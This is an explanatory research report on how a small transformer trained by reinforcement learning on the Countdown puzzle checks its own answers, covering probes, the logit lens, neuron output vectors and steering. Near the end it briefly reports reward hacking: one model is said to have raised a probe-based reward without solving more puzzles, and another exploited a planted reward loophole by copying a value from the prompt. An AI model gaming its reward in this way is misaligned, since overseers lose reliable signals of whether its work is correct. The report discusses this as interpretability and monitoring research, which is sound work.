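# Verification circuits in small transformers trained with reinforcement learning on search tasks

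## What a verification circuit is and what it is made of

A verification circuit is the set of parts inside a language model that determine whether an answer the model has just produced is right. Models that write out long chains of reasoning often check their own attempts as they go. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand, want to know which parts do this checking. The most detailed account so far concerns Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on this game by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for correct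 final answers. This report refers to the trained model as the Countdown model.

Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the Countdown model tries one combination per line. Its first attempt and its fifth, which is also its last, look like this:

```
40 - 14 - 20 = 10 - 20 = -10 (not 28)
...
40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 (this works)
```

After each result, the model opens a parenthesis and writes a verdict token, either "this" or "not". The verdict should depend on whether the number the model has just computed (the candidate) equals the number in the prompt (the target). The model continues searching after "not" and stops to give its answer after "this". The question is what inside the network makes "this" more probable than "not" at that position.

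### The parts of a transformer

The Countdown model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025, *The Validation Gap*), so the target 28 takes up two positions, a "2" and an "8". At every step the model produces a score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. The verdict depends on which of two particular tokens scores higher.

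Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. For what happens next, Lee and colleagues build on a description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, which may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The layers of the network act on it in turn. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in:

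new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

"Hidden state" is just the name for the residual stream at a given layer and position. Because everything goes in by addition, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to the final score for "this" without interpreting the whole network at once, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain. (This covers only the direct contribution. Later layers also transform what earlier ones added, and that part is harder to read off.)

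Attention heads move information between positions. The Countdown model has 576 of them spread over 36 layers, and L17H10 is the usual shorthand for head 10 in layer 17. A head working at one position can draw on that position and earlier ones, never on later ones, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. It first compares the vector at its own position with the vector at each available position and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. This is the query-key or QK part, and it determines where the head "looks". The head then takes a transformed version of the vector at each position, mixes these in proportion to the weights and adds the mix to the residual stream at its own position. This is the output-value or OV part, and it determines what the head copies. In symbols, for a head at position i:

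hᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight the head gives to that position, and W_V and W_O are tables of numbers fixed by training. Elhage and colleagues stress that the QK and OV parts are separable. Two heads could put all their weight on the target and still copy different things from it, so a head's attention pattern is only partial evidence of what it does.

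The rest of each layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. In Qwen2.5 the MLP is of a type called a gated linear unit, or GLU, and Lee and colleagues write its output as a sum over neurons:

GLU(x) = Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ

In this formula j counts neurons instead of positions. The vector vⱼ, neuron j's GLU output vector, is a row of the layer's output weights (W_out). It is the direction in which the neuron pushes the hidden state, and it is the same for every input. The number mⱼ is the neuron's activation, which is how strongly the neuron pushes in that direction for a given input. To get mⱼ, the layer multiplies the incoming hidden state by two sets of weights, passes one result through a nonlinear function (the "gate"), and multiplies it by the other. If vⱼ points towards the token "success", a large positive mⱼ makes success-like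 tokens more likely, and a negative mⱼ makes them less likely. Going by the percentages Lee and colleagues give, the Countdown model has roughly 400,000 such neurons.

The target is in the prompt, and the model writes its verdict many tokens later. MLP layers can't move information between positions, so attention heads must carry the target, or something derived from it, to the position where the model uses it. We can't tell from this which heads do so, or whether they read the target from the prompt. The Countdown model restates the target before it starts searching and repeats it after every failed attempt ("not 28"), so by the fifth line there are several copies the heads could read.

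### From parts to a circuit

A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe the model as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLP layers or single neurons, and whose edges run from one component's output to a later component's input. A circuit is the part of this graph through which the information for the task flows. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the word more loosely to mean a collection of components responsible for some behaviour, and they note that researchers usually do not claim to have found the smallest such collection.

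They also give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. Head L0H0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer, L1N42, responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the score for "Prize". A verification circuit for Countdown might plausibly have the same outline, with heads that copy the target to the candidate's position and neurons that raise the score for "this" when the two match.

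Real circuits are messier. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in 7 classes, and they acknowledge that it still has gaps.

### Four claims about a component

Saying that a head in the Countdown model takes part in the verdict could mean that its activity correlates with the verdict, that it is necessary for the verdict, that it is sufficient to produce the verdict, or that it belongs to a full account of how the verdict comes about. Papers sometimes switch between these meanings, although each requires different evidence.

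Correlation is the easiest kind of evidence to obtain. A researcher records the head's output over many attempts and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers, because a probe can detect that information is present but not whether the model uses it. *COMPASS* (2026) starts from earlier findings that properties like truthfulness can be decoded from several attention heads, and reports that only a few of these heads change the model's answer when their activations are changed.

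A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. The standard test is ablation, which means setting the component's output to zero, or to its average, and running the model again. A failure after ablation is weaker evidence than it looks. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that activations hold many kinds of information at once, so removing them can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. For example, a head that the model needs in order to read numbers at all would pass this test for verification. Ablation can also miss an important head, because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual ones are removed.

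To test whether a component is sufficient, the researcher copies its activation from a run in which the model behaves as wanted into a run in which it doesn't (activation patching) and checks whether the behaviour returns. In the Nobel example, restoring neuron L1N42 alone brings back "Prize". Restoring head L0H0 alone does not, although the head is necessary, because corrupting it breaks the completion. Neither property implies the other. Later components are more likely to be sufficient, since their activations already contain the results of everything upstream. Patching the last hidden state would always restore "this", but researchers would learn nothing about verification from it.

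Completeness is the hardest property of a circuit to establish. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes three tests for a whole circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well on its own as the full model does, minimal if every part of it is necessary, and complete if it includes every component the model uses for the behaviour. A circuit can be faithful but far from complete. Bertolazzi and colleagues found circuits for detecting arithmetic errors that contain under 0.1% of a model's connections and reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly, but they warn that their method doesn't guarantee completeness.

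*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) illustrates how much a good-looking circuit can leave out. It tests whether a published circuit makes the same mistakes as the model it describes. The model made 225 errors on 26,000 test examples, and the circuit reproduced 32 of them. Adding 63 more components (heads at particular positions) raised that to 169, but the circuit then stopped agreeing with the model on 106 examples that the model got right. Random additions of the same structure mostly did far worse, so size alone does not explain the gain. This seems a serious concern for verification, because people most want to explain the cases in which a model accepts a wrong answer.

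Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw a general rule from cases like these. An ablation supports a claim about what that particular edit does on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the result will carry over to other prompts. Lee and colleagues are similarly cautious. They claim to have found a necessary component of what may be a larger verification circuit, and they say they have not uncovered the full one. "Verification circuit" therefore refers to something researchers are still looking for and have so far found only parts of.

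### Checking against the context

Checking an answer in Countdown is unusually easy because the target is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two written numbers. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification. They chose the game partly because this meant they could expect attention heads to play a role and they knew where to start looking.

Most checking works differently. A model needs a stored fact to reject "the Colosseum is in Paris" and has to do the sum to reject "5 + 8 = 16". Lee and colleagues' results do not cover checks that draw on general knowledge, which they call prior-based verification.

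Some arithmetic errors can be caught by comparing written numbers, while others require recalculation, as an example from Bertolazzi and colleagues shows. If a worked solution says "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", a model can catch the error by noticing that 13 and 16 differ. If it says "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the two numbers match, so the model has to recalculate the sum. On errors where the numbers match, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 12%, even though it could give the correct sum every time when it had to complete the equation itself. The model apparently made little use of its ability to calculate when checking for errors.

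The Countdown trace contains a small example of the same thing. In its first line, the model reduces 40 − 14 − 20 to 10 − 20, which is −10, but 40 − 14 is 26, so the correct result is 6. The verdict "not 28" is still right, because neither −10 nor 6 is 28. If the error had produced 28, a check that only compares the candidate with the target would have approved it.

### Which models the evidence comes from

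Most models in this research are small by current standards, with between about a million and a few billion parameters. Lee and colleagues also repeated their tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku. These models label each of their own steps as correct or incorrect and retry the ones they reject. Yu and colleagues measured how often the labels were wrong and proved a result about when such a check is worth having, but they did not trace a circuit.

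Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is good, e₋ the chance that the model rejects a good step, and e₊ the chance that it accepts a bad one. If the model keeps retrying until it accepts something, the accepted step is good with probability

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This value is larger than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1, meaning that the check beats random guessing. For example, it is two thirds when μ is 0.5, e₋ is 0.2 and e₊ is 0.4. The proof assumes a simplified task and unlimited retries, so it is best read as a reason why even a crude check could help in training.

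Bertolazzi and colleagues studied four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, near the top of the range, and looked at errors in text they had written themselves rather than in a model's own search. Both studies address parts of the question, but the detailed tracing of heads and neurons behind the verdict token comes from Lee and colleagues, who did most of it on a single 3-billion-parameter model playing one game.

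## Choosing the task and training the model

To study how a model checks its own attempts, researchers need one that checks often and in places they can find. Lee and colleagues got such a model by using the Countdown task, though this choice makes their results somewhat less general.

### Why Countdown

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of many thousands of responses, so a program has to be able to mark the answers. For Countdown, a few lines of code can extract the final equation, check that it uses only the given numbers and compare its value with the target, so a wrong equation earns no marks for looking plausible.

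The model also has to write out its failed attempts. If it worked out 40 * 14 / 20 silently and wrote only the answer, there would be no verdicts to study. Countdown makes this harder because there are many combinations to search. Even without brackets, three numbers allow 96 sequences of numbers and operators (6 orders times 16 choices of operators), and four allow 1,536. Many of these have the same value, but a 3-billion-parameter model presumably still does better by writing attempts down than by looking for the answer in one step.

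A task is also easier to study if the model checks each attempt against something at a known place in the prompt. Countdown prompts all use the same wording to request an equation that equals a target number, so researchers always know where the target is. The target also changes from puzzle to puzzle. In the card game 24, the target is always 24, so a model could learn it in training and never read it from the prompt.

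The tasks Yu and colleagues used, multiplication and Sudoku, are less suitable in this respect, although a program can mark the answers to both. A multiplication prompt doesn't contain the product, and in a Sudoku prompt the information the model needs to check a digit is spread across a row, a column and a box.

Countdown had already been used to test search in language models. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written-out Countdown searches, including wrong turns. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues (April 2025) used the game to study when it helps to search through attempts one after another. Both studies examined how well models search, whereas Lee and colleagues used the game to study a model's internal workings.

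The drawback of having the target in the context is that the model never needs another way of checking. It also makes the main finding less surprising. Lee and colleagues chose a task that attention heads could plausibly check by attending to the target, and then found heads that do so. Their guess could still have been wrong, and it didn't tell them which heads matter or how many. *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, a blog post from the same project, calls the mechanism "perhaps expected" in hindsight. It names problems whose answer is not in the context as the biggest open question and suggests training another model on such a task, but the later paper uses only Countdown.

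### The training recipe

Training started from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further as an assistant. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen team trained the series on 18 trillion tokens, including data from its specialised mathematics and coding models. The model had therefore been trained on a great deal of arithmetic before it was trained on Countdown.

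Lee and colleagues used the training code from *TinyZero*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a small public reproduction of R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. Pan and colleagues report that a run costs under $30, and that a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters fails to learn to reason on the task while one with 3 billion succeeds. They also say the larger model develops self-verification "all on its own", although *Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* (2025) found that training left the verification-related weights almost unchanged.

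Each prompt contains the numbers and target, with instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final equation inside another. The model receives one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping its reasoning between the right tags. Lee and colleagues don't give the sizes of these rewards. In a Countdown reward function in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, a correct equation receives 1.0, a wrong equation in a valid answer tag receives 0.1, and anything else receives 0. The training library Oumi has the same three levels. If the Countdown model's rewards were similar, the format reward would have mattered mostly at the start of training, when correct answers were rare.

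The main settings were as follows.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training batch | 256 | Puzzles in each round |
| PPO mini-batch | 128 | Examples behind each weight update |
| Longest prompt | 256 tokens | Room for the instructions |
| Longest response | 1,024 tokens | Room for attempts |
| Actor learning rate | 1e-6 | Step size for the language model |
| Critic learning rate | 1e-5 | Step size for the network that predicts rewards |
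| KL coefficient | 0.001 | Pull towards the starting model |

A line such as "40 - 14 - 20 = 10 - 20 = -10 (not 28)" takes about 28 tokens, so the response limit leaves room for some thirty attempts at a three-number puzzle and fewer at a four-number one. The model therefore can't try every possibility. The published settings omit the number of training steps, which matters for replication because the layout of the model's responses depends on how long training lasts.

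### How a reward becomes a weight change

The training method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It uses two networks. The actor is the language model itself, and the critic is a second network that predicts, from an unfinished response, how much reward the response will end up earning. In each round the actor writes responses to a batch of puzzles and the program scores them. PPO then gives every token an advantage, which in the simplest version is

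Aₜ = R − Vₜ

Here R is the reward the response finally earned and Vₜ is the critic's prediction just before token t. If the critic predicted 0.6 and the response earned 1, the advantage is 0.4, and PPO makes token t more likely in that context. A negative advantage makes it less likely.

One lucky response shouldn't change the model too much, so PPO also keeps track of the ratio between a token's new and old probability:

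ρₜ = new probability of token t / old probability of token t

It adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the mini-batch, of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ)Aₜ)

where "clip" holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1, often 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, once a rewarded token has become a fifth more likely, PPO gains nothing by raising it further in the same round.

The KL term is a separate penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model. At a coefficient of 0.001 it is weak. For example, if the starting model gave each token in a 300-token response a probability of 0.72 and the trained model gives each one nearly 1, the penalty is 0.001 × 300 × ln(1/0.72), or about 0.1. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1.0, that penalty is small for a large change in style.

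The reward does not depend on whether the model's verdicts are right, because the program scores only the final equation and the tags. The model could write "not 28" after a correct 28 and still earn the full reward by reaching a correct equation later. Every token in a successful response also shares the credit, so the arithmetic slip in the first line of the 28 example would have earned credit along with the correct last line. It takes many responses for training to favor the tokens that tend to lead to success.

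Training therefore shapes the verdicts indirectly, and it probably discourages false acceptances more than false rejections. A model that writes "this" after a wrong candidate normally stops searching and loses the accuracy reward, but if it writes "not" after a correct one, it can still earn the reward by finding a solution again before its 1,024 tokens run out. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the trained model makes either mistake, so this difference is a guess.

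### From free prose to a fixed format

The Countdown model did not start out writing tidy lines. *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* (2025), the first post in the project's series, reproduces a response from early in training. In full sentences, the model subtracts 18 from 48, divides the result by 21, remarks that the outcome is too large and tries something else. It ends with an equation that it had not tried anywhere in its reasoning. That one remark about size is the only thing resembling a verdict. After longer training, the responses look like this:

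```
90 - 67 + 60 - 12 = 71 (not 49)
...
67 + 60 + 12 - 90 = 49 (this works)
```

Lee and colleagues attribute the change to mode collapse, the tendency of a model to settle on a narrow range of outputs under this kind of training. PPO could cause this by making a layout that happens to go with correct answers more likely, so that the model produces it more often and collects more reward for it. The reward does not encourage variety, and the KL penalty is too weak to preserve the variety the model had before. However, the evidence that this model's outputs narrowed consists of examples, not a measurement of diversity. The earlier studies that Lee and colleagues cite on mode collapse largely concern models tuned on human preferences, whereas this model's reward comes from a program that checks sums.

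The layout is fixed mainly in the part the study depends on. Some responses show intermediate working and others go straight to the result, but when the model runs normally, the verdict in parentheses always follows. The search can be unsystematic even when the layout is regular. In examples that Lee and colleagues print, the model writes the same failed attempt to reach 74 three times in a row, and in another puzzle it breaks the rules by using 38 twice in one line.

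### Labelled time steps

Because the format is fixed, a short script can find every point where the model has just finished a candidate and label that point by whether "this" or "not" follows. Lee and colleagues collected 327,680 labelled steps this way to train their probes. If the model wrote in free prose, someone would first have to decide where each check takes place and what its outcome was.

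*Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero* used the hidden state at the opening parenthesis, where the next token is the verdict, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which word the model is about to write. For the paper, Lee and colleagues moved one token back, to the end of the candidate, where the next token is the parenthesis whatever the verdict will be. This is a somewhat better test, though the model may already be preparing its verdict at that point.

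The labels also record what the model wrote, even when it is wrong. In the response that solves for 49, two of the eight lines give −15 where the correct result is −25. If one of these errors had produced 49, the step would probably have entered the data as a solved case. The labels are therefore closer to "the written candidate matches the target" than to "the equation is correct", and even the first reading holds only to the extent that the model compares the two numbers correctly.

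The attempts are also not all independent, since those in the same response share a target and some are copies of each other. Rejections outnumber acceptances by four to one in the 28 example and seven to one in the 49 example. The paper doesn't report the balance in the full set, which makes a probe's accuracy harder to interpret, because a probe that always answered "not" could score well.

A more basic worry is that the format may have made the mechanism itself simpler. The candidate always comes just before the parenthesis, the verdict is a choice between two words, and the target reappears after each failure. The model needs only one test for equality at one kind of position, and a few attention heads might be enough for that. The early remark that a result was "too large" instead required the model to judge which of two numbers is greater. In prose, a check can also come several sentences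 after the result, or the model can revise it. Lee and colleagues' later tests on other models don't remove this worry, because they gave those models five worked examples in the Countdown model's format to imitate.

### Which token is the target?

Qwen2.5 gives each digit its own token, so a head can be said to attend to "the target token" only when the target has a single digit. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* says that the series uses the tokenizer of the original Qwen models. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Qwen Technical Report* that they built this tokenizer from cl100k_base, the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and changed it to split numbers into single digits. Without this change, a Countdown number such as 28 would be one token, because cl100k_base has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, as *Tokenization counts* (2024) points out. The tokenizer code that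 Hugging Face (2024) hosts for Qwen2, the previous generation, also splits off the space before a number, so the target's tokens contain only its digits.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless define a single time step for the target and measure how much attention each head gives it, without specifying which digit they use. The last digit would be the sensible choice, because the model can combine both digits of 28 at the "8", whereas at the "2" the number could still be 2, 28 or 29. The choice could also affect which heads they count. They keep heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target, so if they measured only one digit, they would exclude a head that put 8% on each digit, or 16% on the whole number. The tokenizer alone doesn't determine whether the heads then compare whole numbers or separate digits.

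## Reading the success or failure signal from hidden states and MLP weights

After the Countdown model writes a candidate, its hidden state must differ between a match and a miss for the model to give different verdicts. Lee and colleagues looked for this difference starting from the output end of the network. They translated hidden states into words, trained probes on them, and searched the MLP weights for neurons that push the hidden state in the directions the probes had found.

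### Turning a middle layer into words

At the end of its computation, the model compares the last hidden state with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If x is that hidden state and u_w is the stored vector for token w, then

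score of w = u_w · x

The highest-scoring token is the one the model would produce if all the remaining layers added nothing.

Lee and colleagues applied the lens just before the verdict token and averaged the probabilities over 300 samples. These are the leading words in some of the last eleven layers, with 不符合 translated as "does not conform":

| Layer | After a correct candidate | After a wrong candidate |
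|---|---|---|
| 26 | "...)" 0.16, "none" 0.06 | "does not conform" 0.06 |
| 27 | "SUCCESS" 0.68 | "does not conform" 0.16 |
| 28 | "SUCCESS" 0.34 | "does not conform" 0.23 |
| 30 | "SUCCESS" 0.28, "yes" 0.08, "bingo" 0.07 | "does not conform" 0.04, "not" 0.03 |
| 31 | "yes" 0.64 | "not" 0.14 |
| 33 | "this" 0.50, "yes" 0.40 | "not" 0.21 |
| 36 | "this" 0.98 | "not" 0.25 |

After a correct candidate, "SUCCESS" is the top word from layer 27 to layer 30, followed by "yes", and then by "this" in layer 33. The earlier words are more interesting because "SUCCESS" and "bingo" are not part of the model's fixed format. The earlier layers apparently represent something like "good outcome" in general, which later layers turn into the word the format requires.

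After a wrong candidate, the leading word up to layer 30 is Chinese. Lee and colleagues point out that success tends to appear in English and failure in Chinese, but Chinese words for "exactly" and "matches" also appear in layer 28 after correct candidates. In *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero*, Lee wonders whether this language split comes from the Qwen base model, but no experiment tests this.

The model almost always writes "not" after a wrong candidate, so the last layer should give "not" a probability near 1, but the average in the column for wrong candidates is only 0.25. The next most likely tokens in Lee and colleagues' chart are a blank space at 0.18 and the digits "2" and "3" at 0.05 each. A few layers earlier, the chart also includes an equals sign and an opening parenthesis. The model writes all of these at other points in a line such as "= 46 (not 28)". Perhaps the average covers several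 positions in each line, and only about a quarter of them come right before a verdict. In that case, the failure words would have much higher probabilities at the verdict position than the table shows.

The lens can also miss information because it detects only what lies along the directions the model uses for output words, and the early layers may not store information in that form. The model may therefore distinguish right from wrong before layer 27, where "SUCCESS" first appears.

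### Training a probe on the finished candidate

A linear probe doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues trained one for each layer on the hidden states at the end of each candidate, with each state labelled 1 for "this" or 0 for "not". In the last line of the 28 example, the labelled state is at the "8" of the final 28.

The probe consists of two vectors, each as long as the hidden state. W[1] stands for "solution found" and W[0] for "no solution". The probe multiplies each by the hidden state x and passes the two scores through softmax, which for two classes comes to

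p("this") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(W[1] − W[0]) · x))

Only the difference between the two vectors affects the result. With the usual training loss, each update changes W[1] and W[0] by equal and opposite amounts, so they should end up pointing in opposite directions, apart from what remains of their random starting values. This matters for the MLP weights below, where Lee and colleagues use the two vectors separately.

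The probe trained on 8 of the 327,680 labelled states at a time. It was checked every 50 steps, and training stopped after ten checks in a row without improvement. Ten checks cover only 4,000 examples, so training may well have ended long before the probe had used the full set. On 512 held-out states, accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. At that sample size, chance can shift a 90% score by two or three percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little.

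The earlier probe in *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero*, trained at the parenthesis, had near-perfect accuracy from the fourth layer onward. The drop to "usually above 90%" is about what one would expect when the probe moves to a position where the model has had one fewer token to prepare the word.

That post also lists the tokens closest to the probe directions in layers 28 to 35. Near W[0] are words for "not" or "should not" in Chinese, Portuguese and Russian, along with the sign "≠". Near W[1] are "Successful", "Exactly", "lucky" and "EqualTo". If the probe had detected only which verdict token was coming, W[1] should be near "this", which appears nowhere in the lists. This argument doesn't work for W[0], because "not" is both the verdict token and an ordinary word for failure. But in layer 34, the neighbours of W[1] include "Weinstein" and a fraction sign, with no obvious meaning in common.

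### What high accuracy in early layers can mean

A probe does surprisingly well after only a few layers. The model may already have compared the candidate with the target by then, since attention heads in the first layers could have copied the target's digits to the candidate's position. But the probe could also reach 90% without the model having made that comparison.

One possible explanation for the probe's accuracy is the imbalance between rejections and acceptances, since a probe that always answered "not" would score 87.5% on the 49 example. The imbalance probably doesn't explain all of it. The scale of Lee and colleagues' accuracy chart goes down to 60%, which suggests that probes on the first layers score well below 87.5%. They would not score that low if the validation set were mostly rejections.

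A probe could also use the candidate's appearance. The targets in the printed examples all have two digits, while the failed candidates include −15, 106 and 109. A minus sign or a third digit would be enough to reject all three without any information about the target. Position in the response is another possible cue. A correct candidate normally ends the search, so the first line is less likely to be correct than a line far down. Such cues are easy to detect in early layers, and together they might account for a good part of the accuracy there.

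The most direct control would be to change only the target. A researcher could take a response whose last candidate is 28, replace 28 with 29 in the prompt and in every "not 28", and run the model over the edited text. The candidate would still be 28, on the fifth line. If the fifth layer's probe then switches from "this" to "not", the probe depends on the relation between the two numbers; otherwise, its accuracy came from something else. A weaker test would use only near misses, such as 27 or 38 when the target is 28. Lee and colleagues report one overall accuracy per layer, which can't distinguish these possibilities.

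In a second study of Countdown, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the game and probed the hidden state at the end of the reasoning. They report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which doesn't depend on the balance between the two. AUROC was 0.912 when the model had only learned from worked examples, and 0.982 after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.974. So the signal isn't limited to one model, although a probe at the end of the reasoning can draw on much more text than one at the end of a single candidate.

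Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score part of the reward, and performance collapsed. Presumably the model learned to raise the score without solving more puzzles. If so, a wrong answer can score high along the probe direction, however well that direction predicts correctness on ordinary responses.

The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a Qwen2.5-0.5B model that learned to exploit a planted loophole in its reward by copying a value from the prompt. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly on held-out data, but reading the output worked as well. A probe is also of little use as a detector in Countdown, because a short script can compare the candidate with the target and be right every time. The probe was useful to Lee and colleagues because it gave them a direction to look for in the weights.

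### Finding neurons that point the same way

A neuron whose GLU output vector lies close to W[1] pushes towards "solution found" whenever its activation is positive. Lee and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity:

cos(v, W) = (v · W) / (|v| |W|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In each layer, they kept the 50 output vectors most similar to that layer's W[1] (the valid vectors) and the 50 most similar to its W[0] (the invalid vectors). Across 36 layers this gives 3,600 vectors, from about 0.9% of the model's 396,288 neurons (11,008 per layer).

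Lee and colleagues suggest thinking of these as the weights that contribute most to the two directions. That is a little generous. A neuron's actual contribution to the probe's score for W[1] is

m × (v · W[1])

where m is its activation. A well-aligned neuron that rarely activates contributes almost nothing, and a neuron with a long output vector can contribute a lot despite poor alignment. The selection uses only the angle.

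Selecting a fixed number of vectors per layer also means that the method would pick 50 even in a layer that had nothing to do with verification. Qwen2.5-3B's hidden state has 2,048 dimensions. If the 11,008 output vectors pointed in random directions, the 50 closest to a probe vector would still have a similarity of about 0.06 or more. Lee and colleagues don't report the similarities, so it is hard to tell how much closer the chosen vectors are to the probe than random ones would be.

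Some of them stand out because of their meaning. The researchers applied the same step as in the logit lens to each output vector and its reverse, and listed the nearest tokens. Five of the seven examples in the paper's table appear here, with the Chinese words translated. The two numbers give the layer and the neuron's index.

| Vector | Group | Nearest words | Nearest words when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
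| 26, 744 | invalid | failed, not enough, can't reach | careful, sufficient, equal, enough |
| 27, 9766 | invalid | impossible, neither, doesn't exist | might, maybe, sometimes |
| 27, 4971 | invalid | inefficient, failed, disadvantage | successfully, smooth, success |
| 27, 10388 | valid | optimism, safely, relief | failure, bad, mistake |
| 30, 8233 | valid | correctly, appropriate, accurately | wrong, incorrect, invalid |

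The last row is very clear. When the neuron at layer 30, index 8233 has a positive activation, it makes words like "correctly" more likely. Layer 26, index 744 is less specific, since "not enough" and "can't reach" would fit a number that is too small better than one that is too large. Most of the vectors with readable neighbours are in the second half of the network, which fits the logit-lens results. The paper doesn't report how many of the 3,600 are readable. Someone who looks through thousands of word lists will find some good ones, so it would help if raters judged these lists mixed with lists from randomly chosen neurons.

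The words nearest a neuron's output vector show what the neuron promotes when active, and its activations show when that happens. In *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, the vectors for words like "success" activate at a correct candidate, but not when certain attention heads are turned off. These observations don't establish how much the model's verdict depends on the vectors. When Lee and colleagues set them to zero, the verdict word "this" became less likely but remained the model's top choice.

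### Why the reverse of a failure vector spells success

A token's score is u_w · v for a vector v and −(u_w · v) for −v, so negating a vector reverses the ranking of tokens. The highest-scoring tokens for −v are the ones whose scores v lowers most. For the neuron at layer 27, index 4971, the list with "failed" near the top has "successfully" at the bottom.

The tokens at the bottom are opposites of those at the top, rather than the unrelated fragments found in many word lists of this kind. This suggests that the model stores success and failure as two ends of one axis.

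This is less surprising given how Lee and colleagues chose the vectors, though. They picked the invalid vectors for their similarity to W[0], which should point nearly opposite to W[1]. Reversing an invalid vector therefore gives one that leans towards W[1], and the words near W[1] are words of success. The selection alone would therefore produce some tendency towards opposites. The effect in cases such as "correctly" and "wrong" is stronger than a slight lean would produce, but we can't say by how much without knowing the similarities.

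For the model to make use of a reversed vector, the neuron's activation has to be negative. This can happen in Qwen2.5 because of its gate function, SiLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

For large positive z, SiLU(z) is close to z. For negative z it is slightly below zero, with a minimum of about −0.28, whereas ReLU gives exactly zero. Suppose the gate's input is −1 and the other factor in the activation is 2. SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, so the activation is about −0.54. A "failure" neuron with this activation adds −0.54 times its vector to the hidden state, which moves it slightly towards success.

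Lee and colleagues conclude that when a candidate is correct, the inactive invalid vectors help the model accept it. They use this to explain why zeroing both the valid and invalid vectors disturbs the verdict more than zeroing the valid vectors alone. The explanation seems plausible but incomplete, because the activation's sign also depends on the other factor. If that factor were −2 instead of 2, the same neuron would have an activation of +0.54 and push towards failure. The argument holds only if the other factor is mostly positive in inactive invalid neurons. Plotting their activations at correct candidates would show whether it is, but the paper's plot covers only the valid vectors.

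### Pushing the hidden state along the probe direction

If the probe direction carries the signal behind the verdict, adding it to the hidden state after a wrong candidate should make the model accept that candidate. This technique is called steering. Lee and colleagues scaled W[1] to length 1 and then changed the hidden state as follows:

new x = x + 20 × W[1]

They did this in every layer from 24 to 36. Because each layer passes on what earlier ones added, the thirteen additions accumulate, and their sum could reach a length of 260 by the last of these layers if their directions agree. The paper doesn't give the normal length of the hidden state, so one can't tell whether this is a small or large change.

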